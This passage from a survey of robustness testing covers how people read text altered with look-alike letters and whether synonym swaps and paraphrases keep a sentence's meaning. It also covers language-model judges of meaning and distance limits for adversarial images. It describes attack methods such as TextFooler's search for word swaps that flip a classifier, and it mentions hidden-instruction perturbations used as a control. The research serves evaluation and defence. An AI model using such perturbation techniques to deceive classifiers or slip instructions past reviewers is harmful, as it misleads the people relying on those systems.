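The image-based method was harder for people than the description-based one, partly because it also changed digits and punctuation. In one example, it changed "3,000" workers to "3,080". A misspelled word usually has only one plausible correction, but readers can't tell from the sentence that 3,080 is wrong. A robustness test that alters characters should therefore leave digits alone or check them separately, especially in maths problems.

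People can also decipher look-alikes in other writing systems. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a study of altered Chinese characters, showed two annotators 572 altered forms without any surrounding text. Some forms used similar-looking symbols from another script, and others split a character into its parts. The annotators identified the original character 99.13% of the time. Some readers can therefore decipher nearly all of these forms, but two annotators are too few to show how much readers vary.

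### LEGIT, a dataset about the limit itself

Eger and colleagues measured how well people read altered text at a few fixed settings. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tried to find the point at which text stops being legible. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains human judgments of single words with some letters replaced by look-alikes.

They started from the 10,000 most frequent words in a large English corpus and kept the 7,600 that had between 4 and 14 letters. To alter a word, a program needs two settings:

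1. The share n is the proportion of letters to replace. The program picks that many letters at random, rounding down.
2. The rank k fixes how good the replacements are. The program lists 12,287 Unicode characters in order of visual similarity to the letter and takes the one in place k.

The program replaced letters with look-alikes, measuring similarity either by comparing pixels or by using one of two neural networks trained on images. In the first round, the share of letters replaced (n) averaged 0.5 and the similarity rank of the replacements (k) averaged 25, with random variation around both. At those values, a ten-letter word has five letters replaced, each by its 25th-closest look-alike.

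Seth and colleagues asked people to compare words instead of rating them on a scale, since people tend to be more reliable when they compare two things. Each annotator saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. They could choose the version that was easier to read, call both equally legible or call both illegible. If someone chose one version, the researchers counted it as legible and concluded nothing about the other. If someone gave either of the remaining answers, the researchers classified both versions.

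Random settings mostly produce words that are either easy or impossible to read, which are little help in finding the limit. The researchers collected the answers in three rounds, adjusting the settings between rounds to make the two versions more alike and the choice harder. This concentrated the judgments on difficult cases, so the proportion of legible words in LEGIT doesn't measure how often people can read altered text in general.

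The researchers collected 30,320 judgments from 150 annotators, after excluding 686 others who failed their first quality check. The final dataset has 21,660 pairs of altered words. Three people judged each pair in the test portion. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, exactly two agreed on 43.6%, and all three disagreed on 7.3%. If people had picked among the four answers at random, all three would have agreed only 6.25% of the time, but at least two would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The 92.7% rate at which at least two people agreed is therefore less impressive than it looks.

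Seth and colleagues then trained models to predict whether an altered word was legible. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of words the model labels legible that really are (here 91%) with the share of legible words it finds (here 90%). Labeling every word legible would score 0.68. The model scored 0.96 on words where all three annotators agreed, but only 0.73 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced. It is therefore much better at screening out clearly illegible words than at judging borderline ones, for which a tester would still need people.

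### Why the number of replaced letters predicts so little

Testers can't rely on a limit on the number of replaced letters to keep text legible. Seth and colleagues tried to predict legibility from how many letters had changed and how much the replacements differed from the originals, but their model agreed with the researchers' own judgments only 56.7% of the time. A similar model, which used the share of letters replaced and the replacements' similarity rank, had an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators' judgments, slightly below the score from labeling every text legible.

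These settings leave out most of the information a reader uses. They don't record which letters changed, although the reading experiments found that errors at the beginning of a word disrupt reading far more than errors in the middle. The same rank can also mean different degrees of similarity. Many symbols resemble a round letter like "o", so its 25th-closest look-alike may still be a good one, while a letter with a more unusual shape may have fewer than 25 good look-alikes. The settings also don't distinguish between replacing an "h" with a strange symbol, which at least shows the reader that something is missing, and replacing it with a "b", which suggests a different word.

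*A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (2020) found something similar for scrambled words. Sixteen people saw a string of letters for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it was a word. They took longer to reject "PENICL", which closely resembles "PENCIL", than "VTAOCE", a scrambled "OCTAVE". A model based on the shapes and positions of the letters predicted these response times much better (a correlation of 0.56) than a count of edits did (0.33). The model also did better in a separate experiment in which people had to identify the scrambled word.

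### What moves the limit

Seth and colleagues tested words in isolation, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what people can read with the help of a sentence. This is reasonable, since readers can often fill in a word even when it is missing altogether. Context helps most when a single damaged word appears in a clean sentence. It helps less when the surrounding words also contain errors, and Hahn and colleagues found that such errors slow reading down. Context also helps little with a number or name that the rest of the sentence doesn't predict.

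When look-alikes replace letters, long words are usually easier to recover than short ones, because fewer other words match the remaining letters. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because an annotator who sees "ban" cannot know that it was originally "man" and will call it perfectly legible. When letters are scrambled, however, long words are harder to recover, because the number of possible orders grows so fast with length.

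Familiarity with both the errors and the script helps readers. Hahn and colleagues found that people's eyes landed on words more often in texts with swapped letters ("innocetn") than in texts with ordinary misspellings ("inocent"), which readers have seen before and which look more like English. In *A compositional neural code*, people told pairs such as AB and BA apart faster when the letters were upright than when they were upside down. Orientation made no difference for AA and BB, so familiarity seems to sharpen the sense of letter order specifically.

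Knowing another script can change which letter a reader sees. The Cyrillic "и" stands for an "i" sound, and the description-based method of Eger and colleagues can use it to replace "i". Someone who reads Russian may accept it, but to other people it looks like a reversed "N". In an experiment by Keller and colleagues, native and non-native English speakers restored sentences about equally well, but the study included only seven non-native speakers and could easily have missed a difference.

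Page design can matter too. In *AIRRI* (2026), four experts in typography, design and psychology judged altered text and said it should preserve the structure of the letters, lines that are easy to follow and contrast with the background. These are professional opinions, and nobody checked them by measuring reading speed or accuracy.

People can decipher more altered text when they have more time. LEGIT's annotators typically took 30 to 45 seconds for 20 pairs, or about two seconds per pair, so their judgments describe what people can read almost at once. Someone willing to puzzle over a word would probably manage more. Keller and colleagues' participants needed about 44 seconds per sentence on average, including typing time, whereas a ten-word sentence takes about two and a half seconds to read at the normal speed in Rayner and colleagues' experiment.

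### Slower reading and failed reading

A perturbation preserves meaning if readers can still recover the content, even if the text becomes slower or less pleasant to read. The letter swaps in the eye-tracking studies easily meet this standard, even the first-letter swaps that added 56% to reading time. So does replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones, which doubled reading time without harming comprehension. Rejecting every change that slows readers down would exclude almost all visible changes to spelling. A time limit makes sense only when the test represents a situation with one, such as reading a road sign or a subtitle.

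Reading speed is also a poor sign of failure, because people can misread a word quickly and confidently. In one of the hardest conditions in Keller and colleagues' experiment, "China gives US regulators access" became "hainc geive us regulafors essacf", which one participant restored as "hain gives us regulators escape". The researchers note that participants who failed tended to produce sentences that made some sense but differed from the original, much as someone might misread "man" as "ban".

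LEGIT's annotators reported which words they could read but never typed them, so a confident misreading counts as legible. This makes the estimates too generous, while the lack of context makes them too strict. The data don't show which effect is larger, which limits how far we can trust LEGIT's lower bound. A tester can catch misreadings by having people type out the altered text without seeing the original, then comparing their errors with those they make when copying clean text. For a benchmark question, checking whether they recovered the words and numbers that determine the answer would be even more direct.

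## When words are replaced or rephrased, does the sentence still mean the same?

Changing whole words is riskier than changing letters. Readers can usually correct a misspelled word, but they often can't tell that a word has been replaced. Someone who sees "baffling" in a film review can't know that the critic wrote "riveting". In one of the studies below, people accepted 94% of mild edits, such as typing errors and repeated words, but only 39% of a riskier group that included synonyms, deleted words and added negations.

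### How programs replace and rephrase words

The most common method is synonym substitution. Some programs take synonyms from a dictionary. Others pick words with similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words appear. A third approach hides a word and has a language model fill the gap. "Good" and "bad" often fit the same gap, and *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) notes that such a model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. The paper's version of this method therefore removes antonyms with a synonym dictionary.

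Most programs then apply a similarity threshold. For two vectors u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A program can compare single words this way, or whole sentences if it uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into one vector.

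TextFooler, a widely studied program from 2019, uses both comparisons. It searches for adversarial perturbations as follows:

1. It ranks the words of a text by their importance to the model's answer.
2. For an important word, it lists up to 50 words with similar vectors.
3. It discards any candidate that falls below the word threshold or the sentence threshold.
4. It tries the remaining candidates and moves on through the ranking until the model's answer changes.

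The search looks for swaps that change the classifier's answer, so swaps that the filter wrongly accepted are much more common among its results than among substitutions in general. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, an accurate classifier should change its answer, and the program will record that change as a success.

Paraphrasing changes the whole sentence. Older programs rewrote it to fit a template of sentence structure, while testers can now ask a large language model to reword it. Tran's catalogue, *perturber*, has nine such rewrites. One changes only the vocabulary, another changes only the structure, and others make the text simpler, wordier or more formal.

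Another of the nine is back-translation, in which a model translates the text into another language and back. According to Tran, a language more distant from the original produces larger changes, so the choice of language determines the severity. A model may paraphrase the same text differently each time, so testers need to save the exact wording they used. Paraphrasing can also make a question clearer and raise the tested model's accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret.

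### A film review that changes sides

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example of a substitution that passed the filter but reversed the meaning. The original review was "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." A classifier built on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, labelled it positive. TextFooler then made three swaps:

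- "riveting" became "baffling"
- "romantic" became "sappy"
- "ride" became "motorbike"

In the altered review, the film-makers deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier labelled it negative. Each new word is related in some way to the one it replaced. "Romantic" and "sappy" can describe the same film, for example, but "sappy" is an insult. All three swaps met TextFooler's thresholds, so the program counted the result as a successful attack. Most readers would probably call the new sentence a bad review, in which case the negative label is correct.

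Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) measured similarity with the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. "This movie is so good" scored 0.90 against "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 against "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that admits "tasty" also admits "bad". Herel and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's training, which consists largely of predicting text from its context. Opposites appear in similar contexts, so they get similar vectors.

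Their alternative averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including restaurant and film reviews. It scores "bad" at 0.63 and "tasty" at 0.95. Training on these labels makes the classifiers distinguish praise from criticism. The method would presumably help less when a date or quantity changes, because those have little to do with the labels.

### Early human checks on translations and reviews

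Michel and colleagues objected in 2019 that tests of translation models ignored damage to the original sentence. If nobody checks the meaning, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial", and the translation model gets the blame for translating it correctly. They proposed comparing the damage on both sides:

- s is the similarity between the original sentence and the altered one, from 0 to 1.
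- d is the share of its score that the translation loses, or 0 if the score doesn't fall.

An attack succeeds when s + d is greater than 1, which means the translation lost more meaning than the source sentence did. The results below are for an older French-to-English model, with three words changed in each sentence.

| Allowed replacement | s | d | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
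| One of the 10 words with the closest vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacement damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source sentence just as much. In one example it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to the nonsensical "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?"). Only the letter swaps damaged the translation more than the source.

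These scores come from chrF, an automatic measure of shared character sequences. To choose a measure, Michel and colleagues had French speakers rate 900 pairs of original and altered sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. chrF's correlation with the ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for two other common measures, so it is still only a rough guide. It also favours letter swaps because they keep nearly all the characters. With a measure that accounts for synonyms, letter swaps still preserved the source better in French, but replacing words with others that have similar vectors did better in Czech and German.

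Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" two texts were. People may well call "The food was good" and "The food was bad" similar, because only one word differs. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed requiring an average of at least 4, so that people on average agree that the meaning is preserved. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym program, averaged 2.70.

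They then made TextFooler's filter stricter until its texts roughly met the standard. They raised the word threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and the sentence threshold to 0.98, and added a grammar checker that rejected any text with new errors. The table shows the ratings and the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts for which the program found a change that made the classifier fail.

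| Reviews | Rating before | Rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on between 53% and 87% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

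Morris and colleagues concluded that language models were relatively robust to synonym substitution when the meaning stayed the same. But their stricter filter probably also rejected many good substitutions, so the success rate with it understates how often a valid attack existed. Herel and colleagues kept TextFooler's original filter and had five people check a sample of its successful attacks. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the success rate fell from 96.4% to an estimated 41.5% once they excluded texts whose meaning had changed. The success rate against the same classifier was only 0.3% with the stricter filter.

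The 41.5% may be too high, because the annotators judged whether two texts had a "similar meaning" and an average of 2.5 out of 4 was enough to pass. The result also varied greatly between datasets, and only 7.2% of attacks on the much longer Yelp reviews succeeded after the human check. Both studies tested old classifiers, but people's judgments of the altered sentences don't depend on which model a tester uses.

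### How many altered items annotators reject

*Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) is a benchmark of altered items from GLUE, an older set of language tasks. Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the generated items either changed the meaning or misled people. Their own breakdown shows that this figure is too high, because automatic filters removed most of the items before anyone read them. One filter kept an item that fooled one model only if it also fooled two others, and another removed items with more than 15% of their words changed.

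Of every 100 film reviews with altered words, about 62 did not fool the other models and 16 had too many changes. Annotators saw the remaining 22 and rejected 12. Across the five tasks, they rejected 53% to 71% of the items with altered words that they saw.

Five annotators labelled each item, and it passed if at least four of them chose the original label. For the film reviews, about two thirds of the rejections occurred because annotators disagreed with each other, so the altered text was more often unclear than clearly reversed.

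This rule would also reject some untouched items. In one of the tasks, people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Qualified annotators got 80.4% of the original items right. If they made mistakes independently, the chance that at least four out of five would be right is

5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 + 0.804⁵ ≈ 0.75

About a quarter of the unaltered items would therefore fail. For film reviews, where annotators were 89.2% accurate, 9% would. The actual rejection rates were 71% and 53%, respectively, so the alterations still seem to have caused most of the rejections.

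Typing errors preserved meaning much better than synonyms did. On film reviews, annotators rejected about 22% of the items they received from a program that makes typing errors, compared with 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. This fits the evidence that people easily understand misspelled words.

Some faulty items also got through. In one published example, a paraphrasing program changed "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" (MMA is mixed martial arts) to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The task is to decide whether this is equivalent to "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the benchmark still labels them "not equivalent", so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

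Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, studied changes that a program makes at random, without searching for a model's weaknesses. They showed 20 people altered texts next to the originals. Each person judged 30 texts with mild edits (character changes, repeated words, and verbs with the wrong number or tense). On average, they judged that 94% of these texts were understandable and kept their meaning.

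Each person also judged 20 texts with riskier edits, which were deleted words, synonyms, reordered words and negations. The results were as follows:

- 39% were meaningful and still fitted the original label.
- 12% were meaningful but needed a new label.
- 49% no longer made sense.

The negations lower these figures because they deliberately reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" Moradi and Samwald don't give separate results for each edit. But if the four edits were equally common and every negated text failed, the other three would still have passed only 52% of the time (0.39 / 0.75). A synonym can be a poor fit even when it is chosen at random rather than by a search, as when the program changed "golf" to "golf game" in a question about the diameter of a golf ball.

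For their tests of language models, Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the texts altered by deletions, synonyms or negations. The annotators corrected labels where they could and discarded texts that no longer made sense. This took about a minute per text, so they stopped at 200 usable texts per dataset.

### Why more labels than meanings survive

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine programs that replace words. Their 378 participants rated how well the meaning survived at 2.11 out of 4 on average, where 2 means that it "somehow" survived and 3 that it "almost" did. The table compares these ratings with the share of altered reviews to which people gave the expected label, positive or negative.

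| Program | Expected label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

A review can lose most of what it says about a film and still sound positive. For the top four programs, people gave the expected label nearly as often as for untouched reviews (88.8%), but none of the nine programs averaged 3 or higher for meaning.

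A text that keeps its whole meaning after rewording will almost always keep its label too, but many texts with different meanings share a label. Labels therefore survive at least as often as meanings do. Morris and colleagues mention a rare exception. If the task is to tell modern English from older English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

Correcting for guessing widens the gap, because Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only two labels. If everyone who couldn't tell guessed at random, the overall figure of 71.86% would mean people recognised the sentiment of only about 44% of the altered reviews, compared with 78% of the untouched ones.

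Changing fewer words made the meaning clearer and better preserved, but it had no measurable effect on the share of expected labels. This makes sense if a single word can reverse a review. A grammatical text also doesn't necessarily keep the original meaning. Participants found new grammatical errors in only 16.4% of CLARE's texts when they compared them with the originals, the lowest share for any program, but CLARE also tied for the lowest meaning score. CLARE and BAE both use a language model to fill a gap in the sentence, which tends to produce words that fit but don't necessarily mean the same as the words they replace.

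For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had people label 5,581 altered texts from a collection of 1.5 million. Five people rated each text on a five-point scale, either for sentiment or for toxicity. The original label counted as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint. This happened for 67.6% of the texts overall, with rates of about 81% for abusive comments and between 48% and 52% for the three sentiment datasets.

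An abusive comment often contains several hostile words, so it may well stay abusive after a program replaces one of them. But the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single adjective, as in one example where IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

The sentiment figures are well below the 71.86% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, even though both studies used film reviews. The rating scale probably explains part of the difference. A text that people found neutral or unclear would usually fail in *TCAB*, but about half of such texts would pass in the other study because people had to guess. Correcting the 71.86% for guessing gives 44%, which is close to the *TCAB* results. Asthana and colleagues describe label preservation as a narrow part of preserving meaning and expect stricter checks to give lower rates.

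### Language models as judges of meaning

The programs in these human studies mostly date from 2018 to 2021. Current language models can rewrite sentences more fluently, but the results for CLARE show that a fluent rewrite can still change the meaning. Testers still have to check for this, and they now often use a language model to do it.

Tran's catalogue, a recent example, contains 68 perturbations in 11 families. Its software applies one perturbation at a time and records the exact settings, so that two studies of "typing errors" can use the same errors. To check the catalogue, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The table gives the share of pairs that the model judged to have the same meaning.

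| Texts | Example | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Doubling the spaces between words | 100% |
| Normalisation | Writing "for example" in place of "e.g." | 100% |
| Padding | Adding quotation marks around the text | 100% |
| Word-level | Typing errors, synonyms, dropped small words | 74% |
| Average for perturbations meant to preserve meaning | | 67% |
| Negative control | Adding hidden instructions | 15% |

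The negative control consists of perturbations that change the content or the task. A judge that approved everything would have accepted these too, so the low figure shows that Llama can tell large changes from small ones. But adding an instruction is a much bigger change than replacing "riveting" with "baffling". Some of the control items also hide their instructions in characters people cannot see. A person would call those texts unchanged, so the control doesn't measure agreement with people.

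Tran also measured edit distance, roughly the share of characters that differ between the two texts. A "same meaning" verdict is unremarkable if the texts are nearly identical. The typical edit distance ranged from 0.13 for the character family to 0.52 for rewrites by a model, so these families changed the text noticeably.

Edit distance is a useful check only if it adds information to the judge's verdict. Tran reports a rank correlation of −0.37 between the two and calls them nearly independent. That seems too strong, because a correlation of this size means the judge tended to reject texts with larger changes. Edit distance still adds more information than the similarity of sentence vectors, which had a correlation of 0.57 with the verdicts. But it measures only how much the text changed, so it can't show whether the judge was right about the meaning.

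The main argument for such judges is scale. At a minute per text, one person would need about 25,000 hours to check the 1.5 million texts in *TCAB*, and human annotators labelled less than 0.4% of them. A model can also apply the same instructions to every item, while human annotators get tired and differ in how they interpret a rating scale.

The main argument against language-model judges is that they may share the weaknesses of the models under test. Llama gave low scores to the character family of changes, which includes look-alike letters and missing vowels. Tran says these scores are by design, since the changes are meant to disturb the text but let a reader recover its meaning. If so, the judge rejected texts that people would accept. A tester who relied on it would throw out some of the most useful items, the texts that people can read but language models cannot.

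Judges can also accept rewrites that change the meaning. In one of Tran's examples, Llama judged "What is the capital of France" to have the same meaning as a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran prints only the start of the rewrite, but a question that opens this way is unlikely to have "Paris" as its answer. A different model wrote the rewrites, which helps because a model that checks its own paraphrases might repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error.

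The verdict also depends on the question asked, as it does with people. One perturbation adds an emotional opening, such as "I'm really eager to know". Llama tended to judge that this changed the message, which is reasonable. But for most robustness tests, the relevant question is whether the right answer stays the same, and if Llama had been asked that, it should have accepted the added openings.

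Tran did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and all 313 pairs came from six original texts, so the pass rates can't establish how reliable the judge is. Romanou and colleagues took a better approach for Brittlebench by using both human experts and a language model.

A single figure for agreement with people can also mislead. A judge that always answered "same" would agree with Moradi and Samwald's participants on 94% of the mild edits but would be useless as a filter. Reporting how many sound items a judge rejects and how many faulty ones it accepts is more informative.

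Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound items and 15% of faulty ones. With mild edits, 940 of every 1,000 items are sound. The judge accepts 893 of these and 9 of the 60 faulty ones, so only 1% of the accepted items are faulty. With the riskier edits, only 390 of every 1,000 items are sound. The same judge accepts about 370 of these and 92 of the 610 faulty ones, so 20% of the accepted items are faulty. A judge that works well for typing errors may be inadequate for synonyms, so people need to check a sample of the accepted items for each type of change.

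## Can a count of changed pixels or characters stand in for human judgement?

Checking altered items with people is slow, so many robustness tests rely on a distance, a number that measures how far an altered item is from the original. A program accepts any change below a fixed limit. Distances are quick to compute and repeatable, but they can't replace human judgment. Changing one letter can reverse a verdict. In one experiment on pictures, targeted changes altered about 90% of people's answers, although slightly brightening the whole picture would have produced a larger distance.

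### Distances for pictures and text

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of the three colours in each pixel. In the examples below, they run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the differences between the altered numbers and the original ones, three common distances are:

- L0, the number of differences that are not zero
- L2, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + …
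- L-infinity, the largest single difference, ignoring its sign

Adding 0.1 to every number gives an L2 distance of √(150,528 × 0.1²), or about 39. The table compares this with two other changes.

| Change | L2 | L-infinity | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every number | 39 | 0.1 | The picture looks a little paler |
| Turn a black square of 10 by 10 pixels white | 17 | 1 | Depends on what the square showed |
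| Shift one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel | 388 | 1 | Almost none |

Shifting the stripes produces the largest L2 distance possible between two pictures of this size, yet the two pictures look the same. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes a similar point about ordinary photographs, where a slight rotation or shift that people hardly notice can produce a large distance.

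A limit can also be too lenient. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then separately added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph. People can't see the noise, but any L2 limit that allows it also allows the pineapple. L-infinity limits have the same weakness. In an example they cite, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, while random noise of that size doesn't change what people recognize in the image.

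For text, the usual measure is edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and substituted characters. A single substitution turns "he is now guilty" into "he is not guilty". The misspelling "hee izz now gillty" is five edits from the original but keeps its meaning. Any limit on edit distance that is high enough to allow the misspelling therefore also allows the substitution that reverses the meaning.

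Dividing the number of changed characters by the length of the text doesn't help. The reversal changes 6% of the characters in the sentence and would change a much smaller share of a full court report, where it would matter just as much. LEGIT's human judgments likewise showed that the number of altered letters is a poor guide to legibility. It is safer to use edit distance to record how much a text changed, as Tran's *perturber* does.

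### Why direction matters more than size

An L2 limit allows any pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Most patterns look like random noise, but a few can be far more effective.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of a picture's d numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and |w| is its L2 size, a change of size ε that is proportional to the weights moves the total by ε|w|. A random change of the same size typically moves it by only ε|w|/√d, because most of its effects cancel out. For a picture with 150,528 numbers, the targeted change is therefore √d, or about 388, times as effective. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than targeted changes by a factor proportional to √d.

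Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for directions that affect people. Their pictures had the same size and pixel scale as the brightening example, so the L2 figures are directly comparable. To guide each search, a program calculated how each pixel value affected a neural network's answer, adjusted the values to make the original answer less likely, and scaled back the total change whenever it exceeded the limit. It repeated these steps 200 to 2,000 times, depending on the limit.

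The researchers showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online, who chose among nine animal categories. When the changes had an L2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Random guessing would miss the original category 89% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that people saw a different animal. But when the researchers aimed each change at a particular new category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the new category, within the same L2 limit, had almost no effect.

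These changes are small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two unrelated photographs, but they are not faint. An L2 size of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 0.077 per number, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. Random noise of similar size does much less damage. On a picture this size, noise with a width of 0.1 has an L2 size of about 22, and it lowered people's accuracy by only about five percentage points in the recognition experiments described earlier.

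### Why the choice of network matters

The networks that guided the successful searches had gone through adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly searches for small changes that make the network fail and then trains it to answer correctly despite them. This makes the network less likely to rely on faint patterns that a small change can reverse. To change the network's answer, the search probably has to alter larger features that people also use, such as the outline of a head.

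An ordinary network can rely heavily on faint patterns that people ignore. When Gaziv and colleagues used an ordinary network to guide their changes to images, the changes fooled other ordinary networks but barely affected people. Changes guided by adversarially trained networks disrupted people's answers more when the training used an L2 limit of 3 than when it used a limit of 1 or 10.

*L-WISE* (2024) used the same kind of search to raise a network's score for the correct category, and found that small changes of this kind also made pictures easier for people to recognise. Some of the changes added new content, such as what looked like an extra antelope in the foreground of one picture.

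In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric reason why ordinary networks are so easy to fool. Starting from random noise, they searched for pictures that a network assigned to a category with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, these pictures varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single category varied in only about 20. If the network's "cat" region extends along nearly all dimensions of the space of possible pictures, then almost any photograph has a neighbour that the network calls a cat, even if it doesn't look like one to people.

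Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood adversarial changes better, as the hypothesis predicts. The size of the gap between the networks' regions and the human category is less certain, because a collection of ordinary photographs understates the variety of pictures people would accept as cats, which also includes drawings and noisy photographs.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found large disagreements between adversarially trained networks and people, which suggests that such networks cannot replace human judges. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which was labelled differently by two of four such networks, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The networks matched individual answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of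 the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

The four scores had to average about 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. They could still have differed from one another, but no network stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a network that shared people's judgments would have scored about 86%. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which played no part in making the pictures, give a fairer estimate of typical agreement. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that withstood adversarial changes better were not measurably closer to people.

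These pictures came from a generator and were not slightly altered photographs, so the result doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues. An adversarially trained network can help find changes that people might notice, but people still have to confirm that they notice them.

### A mathematical limit for every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that no method of sorting pictures into categories can withstand all small changes. Their theorem covers any category that contains at most half of all possible pictures. Suppose each picture has n by n pixels and h colour values per pixel. For any positive number c, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in the category keep their label under every possible change to

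2 + c√h × n

of their values. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, fewer than 1% of a category's pictures can withstand every change to about 630 of the 150,528 values. A related formula for L2 puts the corresponding limit at about 6.3 when each value has 256 possible levels.

The proof treats every possible picture as a point and links two points if the pictures differ in one value. It then runs as follows:

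1. Suppose many pictures in the category were more than 630 links away from any picture outside it.
2. Take this protected core and add every picture within 630 links.
3. In a network of points like this, a set that covers at most half of them grows very quickly when its neighbours join it.
4. The enlarged set would therefore contain more pictures than the category, but by assumption all of them belong to the category. This is a contradiction, so the core must be small.

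Because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, it applies to people too. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels pictures on a screen and leaves meaningless ones unlabelled. A computer stores each answer so that the same picture always gets the same label. If the person leaves most random static unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of all possible pictures. A small change can then turn most labelled pictures into unlabelled ones.

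The phrase "most of them" limits the theorem's practical use, because the theorem gives every possible grid of values equal weight, and nearly all such grids look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that all of them could be far from a boundary without contradicting the theorem. It therefore rules out a guarantee for every picture, but testers can't use it to choose a safe limit for photographs. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is more useful for choosing one, because it started from photographs.

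Dai and Gifford connect their result to line drawings, which carry a lot of meaning in few pixels. They overlay a thin drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random static, and the parachute is recognisable in both. A drawing like this can still have a large L2 size, so the example does not explain sensitivity to changes with a small L2 size.

### When preventing one error causes another

A model can fail a robustness test through excessive sensitivity, changing its answer when the right answer stays the same, or through excessive invariance, keeping its answer when the right answer changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) formally distinguished the two errors, and Tramèr and colleagues showed how a limit on perturbation distance creates a tradeoff between them.

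Suppose turning a handwritten 3 into a 5 takes a change of size 4, while a harmless brightening has size 10. If a test uses a limit of 3, a model can pass it and still misread the brightened picture. If the limit is 10, the test counts "3" as the correct answer for a picture that now shows a 5. No limit avoids both problems, because the change that alters the digit is smaller than the harmless one.

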